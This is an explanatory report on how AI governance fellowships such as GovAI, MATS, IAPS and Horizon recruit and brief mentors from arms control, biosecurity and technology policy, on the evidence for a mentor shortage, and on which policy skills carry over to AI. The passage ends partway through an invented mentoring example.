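# Recruiting AI Governance Mentors from Arms Control, Biosecurity and Technology Policy

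## AI governance programs and their shortage of experienced mentors

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use advanced artificial intelligence, along with the research that informs them. Some practitioners do legal or technical research for policymakers, some lobby legislators, some write internal policies or handle compliance at AI companies, and others try to get governments, companies and outside groups to cooperate. Many newcomers enter through a fellowship, a paid placement of a few months in which someone more experienced guides them through a project.

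Qualified AI governance mentors seem to be scarce. Few people know both how advanced AI works and how governments make decisions, so programs also turn to veterans, meaning people with roughly ten or more years of policy practice in another field. Arms control, biosecurity and technology policy are the obvious fields to recruit from. Their veterans bring comparisons and habits of judgment that may or may not suit AI.

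Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This is close to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large review of the evidence on AI risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so a model that counted as frontier two years ago may not count today.

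Compute is the hardware and processing used to train and run a model. Regulators are interested in it because it is large, expensive and hard to hide, and because few firms supply the chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). By comparison, each dual-use product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (a group of states that restricts nuclear exports) tries to control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

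"Dual-use" describes a technology with both beneficial and harmful applications, but US export rules use the same term for goods with both commercial and military uses. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) records both senses and notes that the term has no standard definition in AI. A former export-control officer and a biologist could discuss "dual-use AI" without realizing at first that they meant different things.

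### What a fellowship consists of

*Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* describes a fairly typical AI governance program. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) brought fellows to London from 8 June to 28 August, paid each a £12,000 stipend, and paired each with a supervisor from its own staff or network. Fellows spent the first two weeks exploring the field, then settled on a research proposal with input from their supervisor, whom they met weekly. They also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts, seminars, workshops, and meetings where they commented on one another's unfinished work. Fellows could produce a report, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post.

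MATS, a research nonprofit that focuses mainly on technical AI safety (research on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm), runs a similar program that also takes governance fellows. MATS (2026) set its autumn cohort at ten weeks. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, fellows in an earlier cohort could expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus written messages in between. Over ten weeks, that minimum comes to ten hours of conversation, so the choice of mentor matters a good deal.

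Programs use the words "mentor," "supervisor" and "adviser" loosely. Strictly, a mentor guides a newcomer's work or career over weeks or months, and a supervisor is a mentor who is also responsible for a particular research project. An adviser is an experienced person whom an organization consults and who doesn't guide a newcomer. By these definitions, most MATS "mentors" are supervisors because they oversee a research project, while the 12 "advisors" who rated prospective mentors for MATS before its winter 2024–25 program were advisers.

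A retired ambassador can advise an AI governance program with an occasional afternoon and no knowledge of machine learning. To supervise, she would need to be available every week for three months and be able to judge the quality of AI research.

### Why few people know both sides

The first reason for the shortage is that the field is young. GovAI published its first research agenda in 2018, and the few people who joined the field that year now have eight years of experience in it, two short of the ten that make someone a veteran elsewhere. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, reports in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that relatively few people in AI safety as a whole have even five years of direct experience. It found that employers therefore look for strong track records outside the field.

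The field's early members came mostly from universities and research groups, though nobody has taken a census. Its entry routes still favor researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 survey of published material on hiring, suggests that a significant share of those who lead AI safety nonprofits are or were researchers, but it has no statistics on this. Researchers who later want government experience face practical obstacles, because the jobs are in Washington or Brussels and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

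In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Montreal research institute Mila, Moritz von Knebel argues that almost all the expertise needed to regulate frontier AI is inside the companies that would be regulated. Regulators struggle to hire specialists because the companies pay more. As a result, someone can easily spend a decade working either in government or on the technology without encountering the other.

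Time alone may not solve this, because AI changes faster than a policy career develops. By February 2026, according to the same International AI Safety Report, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Some teams at frontier companies told MATS that their way of working had completely changed in three years. An official who learned in 2023 what these systems could do would have had to learn it again by 2026. Knowledge of how a legislature works goes out of date much more slowly, which is one reason to hope that a veteran's experience keeps its value.

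### How good the evidence of a shortage is

Employers report fairly consistently that they cannot find enough people with policy experience. *Survey results* (2025), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers 38 leaders of organizations concerned with advanced AI. Policy experience was among the four things they found hardest to hire for, along with chief-of-staff ability, fluent Mandarin, and European citizenship combined with knowledge of AI. 80,000 Hours did not publish counts, so it is unclear how many of the leaders named policy experience.

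BlueDot's conversations with more than ten hiring managers support the same conclusion. The ideal policy lead in its composite portrait has worked directly with government, knows how to get a document to the right person, and has a record of turning technical research into usable memos. BlueDot recommends its own course to candidates who lack an AI background, which is a small reason for caution, though the course is free.

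The most detailed account comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman of MATS held with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organizations told him that they lacked senior people able to supervise, and that each senior researcher could take on only so many juniors before quality fell, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. In governance, the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Teichman's report describes much of that knowledge as tacit, such as knowing when to raise an issue, how to build relations across party lines, and how to get through a bureaucracy. People can't learn it from reading, but they can learn it through mentorship and government internships. MATS cautions that governance made up the smaller part of the interviews and that the report is a synthesis of impressions.

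The best evidence of a supervisor shortage concerns technical research, while the evidence on governance concerns people whom organizations want to hire. The hiring evidence doesn't directly show a shortage of governance mentors, but inferring one is reasonable, since an organization that cannot recruit a former official probably has none with time to teach.

Judging by its numbers, however, the well-known program MATS has no trouble finding people willing to mentor. For its winter 2024–25 program, 87 prospective mentors applied and together asked for 223 fellows, when the program had about 80 places. In governance and strategy, 15 people applied to mentor and MATS accepted 6, close to the acceptance rate for the whole pool. By summer 2026 the program had grown to 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

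Programs need more than willing mentors. MATS had its 12 advisors score the applicants out of ten, accepted those who scored seven or above, and took only some of those between five and seven. Its published figures don't show how many of the 15 governance applicants had worked in a government. Governance mentors had been scarcer not long before. After the winter 2023–24 program, an organizer at MATS wrote that factors outside its control limited the governance side, and that it was making substantial efforts to reach potential governance mentors. The organizer also asked whether governance jobs would go to experienced policy researchers from other fields, in which case it might make more sense to retrain professionals than to train juniors.

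*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is the broadest attempt to pull such material together, but it found little about governance. In late April 2026 the reviewer, who acknowledges having been around the field for only four months, gathered every relevant post and document from about the previous three years. The reviewer counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy roles, guessed that they graduate a few hundred people a year, and described public information on what governance organizations need as "close to zero." The most comprehensive account available was a 2023 post by Sam Clarke. Unpublished data, which others cannot check, suggested a high need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

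These accounts are also not independent of one another. The 2026 review relies heavily on MATS and cites BlueDot, and several of the interview rounds probably included the same few dozen organizations.

In early lists of questions worth researching, field-builders included whether a mentorship bottleneck existed, and they proposed a very short survey asking established AI governance people how many hours a month they spent on mentoring. They suspected a bottleneck because even light involvement from a senior person can help a newcomer a great deal, but the benefits come late and are hard to see, so senior people are likely to mentor less than would be best. Nobody appears to have published such a survey since. The closest available percentages come from Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), which reports that 35% of organizations struggle to fill AI roles and that senior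 posts are especially difficult to fill. That survey covers AI jobs across the British economy, so it provides almost no information about who might mentor a governance fellow.

The evidence appears to moderately support the claim that governance employers want more people with government experience, but only weakly support the claim that governance programs are short of experienced mentors. The second claim may still well be true.

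### The case for looking to other fields

The argument for recruiting veterans has three premises:

1. Experience of policy is scarce inside AI governance.
2. People in other fields have it.
3. Enough of it applies to AI.

If all three hold, a program that wants experienced mentors has good reason to look outside.

The 38 leaders who answered 80,000 Hours thought that one to three years of policy experience was plenty for someone entering an AI policy role. They were describing what a new hire needs to be useful, and did not address whether someone with two years in government can teach the tacit part of the job. If such people can, the field might develop its own mentors fairly fast, and recruiting ten-year veterans would be helpful but not necessary.

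Governments have negotiated arms treaties, regulated dangerous pathogens and set technical standards for decades, and the people who did this work are not hard to identify. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety, once published a list of the kinds of people it most hoped to draw into AI governance. The list included national security experts with experience of treaties, biologists who had helped write biosecurity policy, technology policy experts who had worked on standards, and people with ten or more years in any profession. Some people with these backgrounds have already moved into AI governance, including a senior fellow listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* who has more than two decades of experience in national security and technology policy.

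It is unclear how many experienced people would be available to mentor. When MATS invited about 30 people to rate mentors, 12 were able to do it, and those were people already in or near the field. A former official with no prior interest in AI may be harder to recruit, especially as a supervisor.

Only the third premise is in dispute. Those who accept it most readily tend to think AI resembles something governments have handled before. The 2025 paper that counts chip suppliers, for example, also proposes AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Someone who spent twenty years on nuclear inspections has a great deal to teach if the resemblance is close, but may confidently teach things that are wrong if it is loose.

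An AI governance grantmaker interviewed by the 2026 reviewer argued that experience in political advocacy is less valuable than it looks. The grantmaker said that feedback in policy work is so weak and slow that even people who do the work directly learn little about which of their actions succeeded or whether a policy reduced the risk, and that advocates often disagree strongly with one another. The reviewer notes that this person went into grantmaking early in their career and so has some stake in the answer. If the grantmaker is right, a long career in another field may not have taught a veteran which policies worked there.

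But it seems to apply unevenly. Policy veterans may wait decades to learn whether a treaty made the world safer, or never find out, but they learn within days whether a memo reached the minister or whether a committee chair would take a meeting. Someone with twenty years of that quick feedback has probably learned something from it. Such knowledge is much of what the MATS interviewees found missing in governance candidates, and very little of it depends on what the memo is about. Advising a newcomer on what the memo should recommend is harder, because the value of that advice depends on whether AI resembles the veteran's old subject in the ways that matter. It also depends on how quickly a senior person can learn enough about AI to judge, which people disagree about.

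## How programs use officials and experts from other fields

Officials and experts from other fields take part in AI governance programs as mentors to newcomers, advisors to organizations, guest speakers who answer questions, and learners who may mentor later. A speaker gives up one evening, while a mentor who supervises a fellow may have to answer messages every day for ten weeks, so someone who does well in one role could be a poor choice for another.

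Programs use similar job titles for different roles. A "fellow" at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan think tank, is there to learn. A "fellow" at the Frontier Security Institute, which works on AI and national security, is usually an experienced person who advises the institute. A "senior fellow" at the Horizon Institute for Public Service is a professional whom Horizon places in a government office or think tank for a year.

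### Mentoring a newcomer

Horizon's Career Accelerator is probably the clearest case of policy practitioners mentoring people who want to enter AI policy. Horizon matches each participant with an experienced practitioner from its network, which includes its current and former fellows. The program runs online from September 2026 to May 2027, according to the call for applicants, which the La Follette School, a public affairs school in Wisconsin, reposted for its students as *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*. An optional training period of four to six weeks takes up to five hours a week. The rest of the program, including mentoring, usually takes less than two hours a week.

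Applicants send a CV and short written answers. Horizon then invites some of them to further stages, which may include an interview, a short paid work test and reference checks. It sets no minimum for education or experience. Participants can request up to $100,000 for career expenses, such as living costs during an unpaid policy job or a move to Washington. Horizon did not publish whether it pays the mentors, or how much.

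These mentors give career guidance and don't oversee research. Someone who knows how a congressional committee hires can do this well with little knowledge of AI, so career mentoring suits veterans. But a mentor described as "experienced" may not be a veteran. Horizon's main fellowship requires no previous policy experience and lasts up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, so a former fellow could be mentoring others after two or three years in policy, well short of a veteran's ten.

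IAPS mentors act more like supervisors. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes a full-time program that runs from 22 February to 14 May. Fellows spend two weeks together in Washington and then ten weeks on a project with a mentor, whom they meet weekly. A fellowship coordinator coaches each fellow every week on career plans, project management and productivity, so the mentor can concentrate on the policy work. IAPS pays senior fellows $24,000 and other fellows $18,000, plus $3,000 for those based in Washington or London. Applicants who pass the first round complete a written task and a recorded interview, and finalists have a live interview. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows, compared with 28 on its 2026 list, so it will presumably need more mentors.

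Amanda El-Dakhakhni, one of four mentors IAPS features from its 2026 cohort, mentors on national security. She held policy and legal posts in the US Senate, a US Attorney's Office and the White House, and spent several years advising technology companies, including Uber and Cruise, General Motors' autonomous-vehicle division. IAPS gives no dates for her earlier jobs, so it is hard to tell whether she meets the ten-year definition of a veteran, but she has the mix of government and industry experience that programs look for outside the field.

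She is also a director at IAPS, so she mentors as someone who moved into the field rather than as a retired official who agreed to supervise a fellow. Her example shows that people with long experience elsewhere can become AI governance mentors, but not that they can do so without first taking a job in AI governance.

### Advising an organization

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, set up the Frontier Security Institute in June 2026. CAIS (2026) described it as a "translation layer" between frontier AI companies and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. Its executive director, Isaac Harris, served 23 years in the Navy, and its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, was once acting Secretary of Commerce.

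In July the Frontier Security Institute named 14 fellows as advisers. They help with assessments, wargames and briefings that the institute prepares for program offices, congressional staff and the intelligence community. Most come from defense and intelligence. James Olson was a CIA analyst for 34 years, and Joseph Mait, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, spent 30 years in federal service. Others had already worked on questions that matter to AI governance. Gabriella Carney led policy on semiconductor and AI export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers many US export rules. Alexander Rubin led the CIA's analysis of Chinese technology, including chips.

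The institute advertised "decades" of experience, but one of the 14, Dennis Murphy, is still a doctoral candidate. No career in biosecurity policy or treaty negotiation appears in the short biographies. One list is weak evidence, but if it is typical, national security organizations recruit advisers who know the military, the intelligence agencies and the technology, and they either look elsewhere for people who negotiated arms agreements or don't look for them at all.

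The institute's announcement did not mention pay or a term of service. Frontier Security Institute's *The Team*, from a preview version of its website, lists some terms, though they may have changed since. The affiliation is open-ended, and people join by invitation or application. Fellows usually keep their main jobs at universities, AI companies, defense contractors or think tanks. They may publish papers and memos under the institute's name, subject to its editorial review, and the institute may engage them on particular projects, such as testing an AI system. This is more than advisers normally do, but it doesn't include responsibility for a newcomer.

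An adviser who understands only part of a problem can still be useful, because the organization's staff can supply the rest. If a former destroyer captain misjudges how an AI system works, a colleague who knows the technology can correct him before a briefing goes out. A newcomer who hears the same mistake from a mentor may not know enough to notice it.

### Speaking and answering questions

GovAI fellows meet many experts besides their supervisor. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* runs in Washington from 18 January to 9 April 2027 and pays $21,000. Like the summer fellowship in London, it gives each fellow a supervisor and includes question sessions with AI policy experts. Applicants submit a written application and take a reasoning test of about 20 minutes, then do a paid work test, and then have an interview and reference checks.

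GovAI also runs a free part-time course for people who already work in the US government or at think tanks. Each week for twelve weeks, participants can question an expert. Past guests include staff of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, former employees of frontier AI companies, and people who helped draft state and federal AI proposals. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another think tank, ran a similar course in Washington in summer 2026. Its 20 participants heard from more than ten speakers in eight weeks, according to FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*. Neither GovAI nor FAI published a fee for speakers.

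GovAI's past guests mostly worked on AI already, so they are weak evidence that programs invite former treaty negotiators or biosecurity officials to speak. The format would still suit such people. A former inspector could spend an hour on how two governments settled the rules for visiting a missile site, and the audience could ask whether anything similar would work for a data center. But a fellow who builds a paper on that comparison three weeks later won't have the inspector there to point out where it fails.

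### Entering as a learner

Many experienced people join AI governance programs to learn. Ten of the 28 fellows on IAPS's 2026 list have the senior title. One fellow, Gabriela Ramos, led UNESCO's work on an AI ethics agreement that 194 countries adopted. Calvin Duff spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, and Kristina Kempkey has worked in national security and foreign policy for more than 20 years, partly at USAID, the US foreign aid agency. Kevin Cutright is a retired Army officer who taught philosophy at West Point.

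Several already had experience with AI. Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior Army official, had co-authored the Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons. Ben Carroll works at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Duff had built neural networks at a NASA research center before he became a diplomat. "Senior" also covers people without a long policy career, such as a Marine Corps pilot who had used AI to write military requirements faster.

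Their work during the fellowship can draw on what they did before. Bourcicot worked with The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, to support the implementation of state AI safety laws and to bring senior people together on verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. IAPS has an "applied" track for this sort of work, which it recommends to people from government or program management who want to turn their existing skills into AI policy experience. Fellows on the track might run a workshop, work on a policy memo or help assess grant applications.

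The Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, created a fellowship for mid-career professionals. MyCVCreator's *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*, a copy of the call for applications, defines mid-career loosely as ten or more years of professional or advanced academic experience. The ideal candidate had worked in a field such as arms control, verification, diplomacy or counterterrorism, and did not need to be an AI specialist. Applicants had to be US citizens and to send a CV and two references. The organizers announced no stipend and planned activities from November 2025 to July 2026, which they tried to fit around participants' jobs.

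The Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator, run by a think tank called the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), is the most selective of the learner programs with published numbers. IST (2026) invited applications from nuclear policy practitioners, typically with seven to ten or more years of experience, for a program that runs from March to December 2026. It chose 26 people from more than 100 applicants, according to *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). Based on their listed employers, 14 work for the US military or a federal department, including four on the Joint Staff. Another four work at nuclear weapons laboratories or a weapons plant, and the rest work at NATO, the UN, research institutes, nonprofits and a university system.

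Participants keep their jobs, and their employers presumably keep paying them. The Carnegie Corporation of New York gave IST $400,000 for the program, or about $15,400 per participant if all of it goes to this cohort. IAPS pays each senior fellow more than that in stipend alone. Training people who stay in their jobs is therefore comparatively cheap, but they have less time to learn.

It isn't clear how many of these learners will mentor anyone in AI governance. The calls for applicants contain no commitment to mentor afterwards. The Council on Strategic Risks hoped that its participants would form a "community of practice," and IST wants a global network of people who can turn knowledge of AI into nuclear policy. IST chose people partly for how close they are to nuclear decisions, and its program concentrates on what happens when governments put AI into nuclear weapons systems and the systems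 around them, which is a narrower subject than AI governance. A graduate would be well placed to advise a newcomer on AI in early-warning systems, but might know little about how to regulate a frontier AI company.

### Who is on the published mentor lists

Published lists suggest that most supervisors come from AI research or AI governance. The two lists suitable for counting are the four featured mentors from IAPS and the 12 in *2023 Mentors* from ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England. Onni Aarne appears on both, so there are 15 people in total. Twelve of them were working mainly on AI when the lists appeared and had no long earlier career in another policy field.

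The other three are a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, a graduate student in international security, and El-Dakhakhni. Among the 12 AI mentors, Shaun Ee had coordinated cyber policy for Singapore's government before he moved to AI governance, and Krystal Jackson had held short fellowships at two US agencies. But none of ERA's mentors appears to have had ten years of policy practice, and six were still graduate students.

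Other programs give only partial information about their mentors' backgrounds. The eight governance streams that MATS advertised for autumn 2026 all involve research on AI or its effects, with subjects such as federal insurance for AI disasters, AI treaties, and coordination between China and the West, but readers can't tell from the subjects where the mentors learned them. On a different track, MATS lists Benjamin Chang, who served in the White House and has drafted a book-length report on national security and advanced AI. GovAI's call for winter fellows names no supervisors. GovAI reports that its staff, affiliates and alumni include people who have worked at the National Security Council, in the Senate and in several departments, but it doesn't say how many of them supervise fellows.

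The count has serious limits. It covers only fifteen people, and IAPS presumably featured mentors who would attract applicants. The ERA list is three years old, and one of its biographies was already years out of date when the list went up. Sorting people by background also takes some judgment. Someone could reasonably count Ee as a cyber policy official, or El-Dakhakhni as an AI policy professional, since that is her current job.

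The pool also looks narrow because some people mentor for more than one program. Aarne mentored for ERA in 2023 and for IAPS in 2026. Mauricio Baker, who works on verification and mentors for IAPS, is apparently also the Mauricio who supervises AI treaty projects for MATS.

Programs seem to get expertise from other fields through their fellows at least as often as through their mentors. One MATS mentor, whose stream covers the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, wants fellows with some background in topics such as national security or game theory. Another lists national security experience or deep knowledge of biology among the useful qualities in a fellow, and hopes to learn from fellows. In such pairings, a fellow new to AI governance may know more than the mentor about how governments behave.

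### How programs brief veterans on AI

The Council on Strategic Risks' course had nine hours of class time over five months, split into six 90-minute meetings, half of them online. Participants did assigned reading beforehand, and the meetings included guest experts and open debate.

Participants also did scenario exercises, working through plausible futures for advanced AI and its military use. The first exercise was scheduled for 13 November 2025, four days before the first class, and the second for 7 May 2026, after the last class. The program was to end in July with two matrix games, played on one day, about how a crisis involving superintelligence might escalate. In a matrix game, players say what they want to do and argue why it would work, and an umpire weighs the arguments.

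Running one exercise before the course and another after it would be a good way to measure what participants learned, but the organizers did not announce any plan to compare the two. Scenario exercises also suit people from national security, who often know the format already and can concentrate on the AI instead of the rules. But participants also absorb the designers' beliefs about AI, and those with little technical knowledge will struggle to tell realistic assumptions from ones that merely make the crisis more dramatic.

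IST tries to deal with this by showing nuclear experts real AI systems. Its program starts with five days in the San Francisco Bay Area, where participants meet people who build AI, watch live demonstrations and go through developers' methods for evaluating models. Monthly online seminars follow, and small groups produce policy tools or frameworks. The exercises cover familiar problems such as early warning, verification and crisis communication. Sahil Shah, who leads the program, wants participants' judgments to reflect "how these systems actually behave in the real world."

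GovAI's course for serving officials relies more on reading. Each week for twelve weeks, participants spend three hours on assigned texts or podcasts and two hours in an evening session, for a total of about 60 hours. The syllabus covers how companies develop general-purpose AI, the chips, energy and data centers it requires, its economic and military effects, and existing and proposed regulation. To list the program on a résumé, participants must attend at least nine sessions, write a short memo or op-ed, and pass an exam in the form of an interview. It is the only briefing course described here with a published test of what participants know at the end.

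Some programs are shorter and less demanding. The Frontier Security Institute has planned a week-long AI policy certificate with George Mason University for federal policymakers. FAI's Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship is open to policy professionals with no technical background and gives each fellow a mentor for a memo or project.

Sixty hours is about a week and a half of full-time work. In that time, a person can learn the main terms, what a model needs to run, which laws exist and who disagrees with whom. That seems enough to ask a specialist good questions. It seems too little to judge whether a fellow's technical proposal would work, and GovAI does not claim otherwise.

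### Whether a senior professional can learn enough in weeks

In recent interviews about hiring, several senior staff at AI safety organizations suggested that a capable senior professional could reach a working knowledge of the field in weeks. The judgment and outside relationships such a person brings would take years or decades to acquire. As evidence, the interviewers described a senior hire with no experience in AI safety who took a job dealing with outside institutions, learned enough in weeks, and made the organization much more efficient.

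The claim rests on only seven interviews and one written reply, and one of the interviews was a follow-up with someone who had already contributed. Most of the organizations did governance work or recruited and trained people for the field. The interviewers had also tried to enter the field as non-researchers, so they had some reason to welcome the answer. More importantly, the claim was about operations, management and similar jobs. Supervising research came up only indirectly, when participants disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager without a background close to research would struggle. Another thought such a person could learn the context in weeks and that seniority mattered more.

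One reader of the published interviews was "pretty skeptical" that people could learn so fast. The reader thought it would take either a great deal of individual mentoring, which probably nobody provides, or learning materials that don't yet exist, and suspected that people who made the claim had low standards. In a later reply, the reader, who acknowledged having little management experience, wrote that an accountant at an AI safety organization might never need to understand its strategy, but that others will gain influence over decisions that depend on it. The reader added that people in the field see the world in very different ways, and that a newcomer can reduce those views to a few bullet points and believe they have understood them, as the reader admitted having done.

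Both sides may be right about different jobs. To coach someone for a Senate interview, a mentor needs to know the Senate and just enough about AI to follow the conversation. An adviser needs to know a bit more. A supervisor has to notice when a fellow has misread a technical paper or chosen a question that someone answered last year, and a few weeks of reading probably isn't enough preparation. The skeptic's point about bullet points applies particularly to mentors, because newcomers ask them which problems matter most. A recently briefed veteran might pass on a tidy summary of the field's disagreements without knowing which are still open.

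The fellowships veterans take are some evidence that a few weeks is too short to learn the field. At least four of the ten senior fellows at IAPS in 2026 were linked to another program or institute of this kind. Duff had already completed a fellowship at GovAI, Kempkey had done research at MATS, and Cutright and Michelle Parker, a former US diplomat, were both affiliated with the Council on Strategic Risks. More than half of the fellows in IAPS's last cohort extended their stay by 4 to 12 weeks. But people also take fellowships to meet employers or finish a report, so this doesn't establish how long the learning took.

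Nobody seems to have run a direct test, though one would be fairly simple. A program could ask recently briefed veterans and established AI governance researchers to comment on the same draft papers, then have a panel rate the comments without knowing who wrote them.

Programs can also avoid the problem by pairing people from different fields. In one part-time fellowship, an AI specialist and a nuclear specialist spend ten months writing a report together, with senior experts as mentors. The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the Council on Strategic Risks publish the reports. Neither partner has to learn the other's field well enough to work in it alone. A program could pair mentors the same way, with a veteran to advise on the politics and an AI governance researcher to check the substance, but this would use two scarce mentors instead of one.

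### What limits recruiting

Supervising takes time beyond the weekly meeting. Some MATS governance mentors typically answer quick questions within a day, one sets aside a few hours a week in total, and another likes a daily progress message.

Mentors are also a main source of projects. The stream on China and the West gives fellows a shortlist of projects in the first week, and other streams pitch several ideas and let fellows try one before choosing. To do the same, a retired official would need a few AI questions that a newcomer could answer in ten weeks. Coming up with them is probably harder for the official than finding an hour a week, and a briefing course doesn't teach it. Practical projects like those on the IAPS applied track are a better match, since a retired official may know exactly what a useful workshop or memo looks like.

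Mentor pay is harder to assess because programs publish what they pay fellows but not what they pay mentors. The fellowship figures do indicate what an experienced person could earn elsewhere. IAPS pays $24,000 for three months, equivalent to $96,000 a year. Horizon's 2027 fellowship has a new senior level for people with about 12 or more years of experience, which pays at least $190,000 a year plus a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits. Horizon also has a fellowship that places experienced people in executive branch offices as fast as possible. According to Opportunity Desk, a listings site that reposted the notice, that fellowship's senior track is for candidates with about 10 to 15 or more years of experience and encourages people who have served in government.

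So Horizon is competing for people whom fellowship programs might want as mentors. Sending them into government may be right, because one experienced person there can influence a decision this year, while a mentor's influence comes later and through other people. But a veteran in a full-time government post will have little time to supervise.

Employers also impose limits. GovAI plans to spend no more than $20 a head on the dinners at its evening sessions, and tells participants to check with their ethics office whether they may accept them. IST asks applicants whether they need their employer's approval, so that it can help them get it. Supervising a fellow who writes about the official's own department surely raises an ethics question too, since even accepting a dinner can.

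Leaving government removes only some of these constraints. US law bars some former senior officials from lobbying their old agencies for a year or more, and anyone who held a security clearance must still protect classified information. A former arms inspector could explain in general terms how an inspection works but might have to leave out the episodes that taught her the most. An AI company that employs a former official may also restrict what she can say about its products.

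Some experienced people from other fields never hear about opportunities to mentor. Participants in the hiring interviews described personal connections as the usual way into operations and management jobs at AI safety organizations. One argued that senior outsiders can learn what they need in weeks and mainly lack a link to the field. Programs such as IAPS and GovAI also rely on connections, finding mentors among their own staff and contacts, so they are unlikely to reach a biosecurity official who knows nobody in AI.

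Finally, mentors choose whom they work with. IAPS collects fellows' preferences and proposes a match, but the mentor has the final say. At MATS, applicants apply to particular streams and may face extra evaluations that vary by stream. This probably helps recruiting, because a busy person is more likely to agree to mentor if she can turn down a poor match. It also means that a program can't just assign its one former treaty negotiator to the fellow who would learn most from her. She may prefer someone who already knows the treaties and so has less to gain.

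## Policy skills that carry over to AI

A former treaty negotiator who agrees to mentor may know little about AI, but she has policy craft, the skill of getting decisions made in government and getting officials to carry them out. A nuclear official's subject knowledge includes how a centrifuge enriches uranium, while her craft includes knowing whose signature an export license needs and which office will delay it.

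New Zealand's government makes a similar distinction in its Policy Skills Framework, which divides what policy staff need into knowledge, applied skills and behavior. The framework lists expertise in a particular portfolio separately from skills such as strategic thinking and collaboration. An article on Apolitical, a learning site for public servants, recommends it for everyday policy work in any portfolio or jurisdiction. If policy skills are that general, most of what a veteran knows about government should be useful in AI governance.

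### The parts of policy craft

Policy work starts with knowing who decides and when. Legislators in 48 US states have introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, and most will probably never reach a vote. To influence a bill, a newcomer has to find out which committee has it, who drafts for the chair, and when the committee stops accepting amendments. A veteran can often learn all this by phone in an afternoon, while newcomers tend to overlook it and work on their argument.

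Busy officials also need short documents. Samuel Hammond of FAI told Transformer that congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. One draft federal framework for frontier models runs to nearly 270 pages. A mentor could ask a fellow to condense a proposal of that length into one page on what the boss should do, by when, and who will object.

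Objections often come from other agencies, which can delay a proposal for months if they hear about it late. For example, before a draft export rule leaves the Commerce Department, a mentor might have the fellow write the two-sentence objection that the State Department and the Pentagon would each send back. The fellow then revises the draft until at least one of them would have no objection.

Drafting terms that someone can enforce is harder. The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads each but included no means of verification. Cortino (2025), in *Negotiating Stability*, calls it a "gentleman's agreement," though he also thinks it achieved its aim. A newcomer can take a term like this and write down what an inspector would have to see to conclude that someone had broken it. If no such evidence would be available to an inspector,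 the drafter must change the term or accept that compliance depends on goodwill.

Cortino studied the treaty in a program for future arms control experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The program divided 20 early- and mid-career people into groups of four and assigned each group a past treaty. Each group wrote a short paper from primary sources, then briefed the others alongside a key figure from the negotiation. His group interviewed people connected with the talks and found that they supplied context missing from formal sources. A fellow whose organization is about to negotiate a joint statement could try a smaller version of this by listing, in order, the requests she would give up and then guessing the other side's list.

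The person running a crisis exercise has to decide what the players know, what they find out late, and how long they have. A fellow could write a one-page scenario about a stolen AI model, then remove information until the players have to act without being certain. She would also have to lead the discussion afterwards, when a senior player may be reluctant to explain a choice that turned out badly.

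A mentor can also introduce a newcomer to people who will agree to talk. *Network Intervention*, based on interviews with 40 people who had been through a formal mentoring program at a Beijing software laboratory, identifies access to senior people as one way the program changed participants' networks. The newcomer's task is to write a three-sentence email that the mentor can forward without editing. The mentor is vouching for the newcomer, so the email should ask for something small and specific.

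### An invented example: from a ten-page paper to a clause

The people and documents in this example are invented. A fellow has written a ten-page paper on reporting AI incidents. Three pages define terms, three describe how aviation and medicine collect accident reports, and three compare options. The last page recommends that "developers should promptly report significant incidents to an appropriate authority." Her mentor worked on chemical safety in a state government for 15 years and knows little about AI.

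The mentor first asks the fellow whom her paper is for, and she has nobody in mind. He makes two calls and learns that a state senate committee will vote in nine days on a bill that already defines which AI models it covers. The committee can amend the bill, but it has no money for a new agency. So the fellow drops her page-and-a-half proposal for a national incident center and instead names the state's Office of Emergency Management, which already has staff answering the phone at night.

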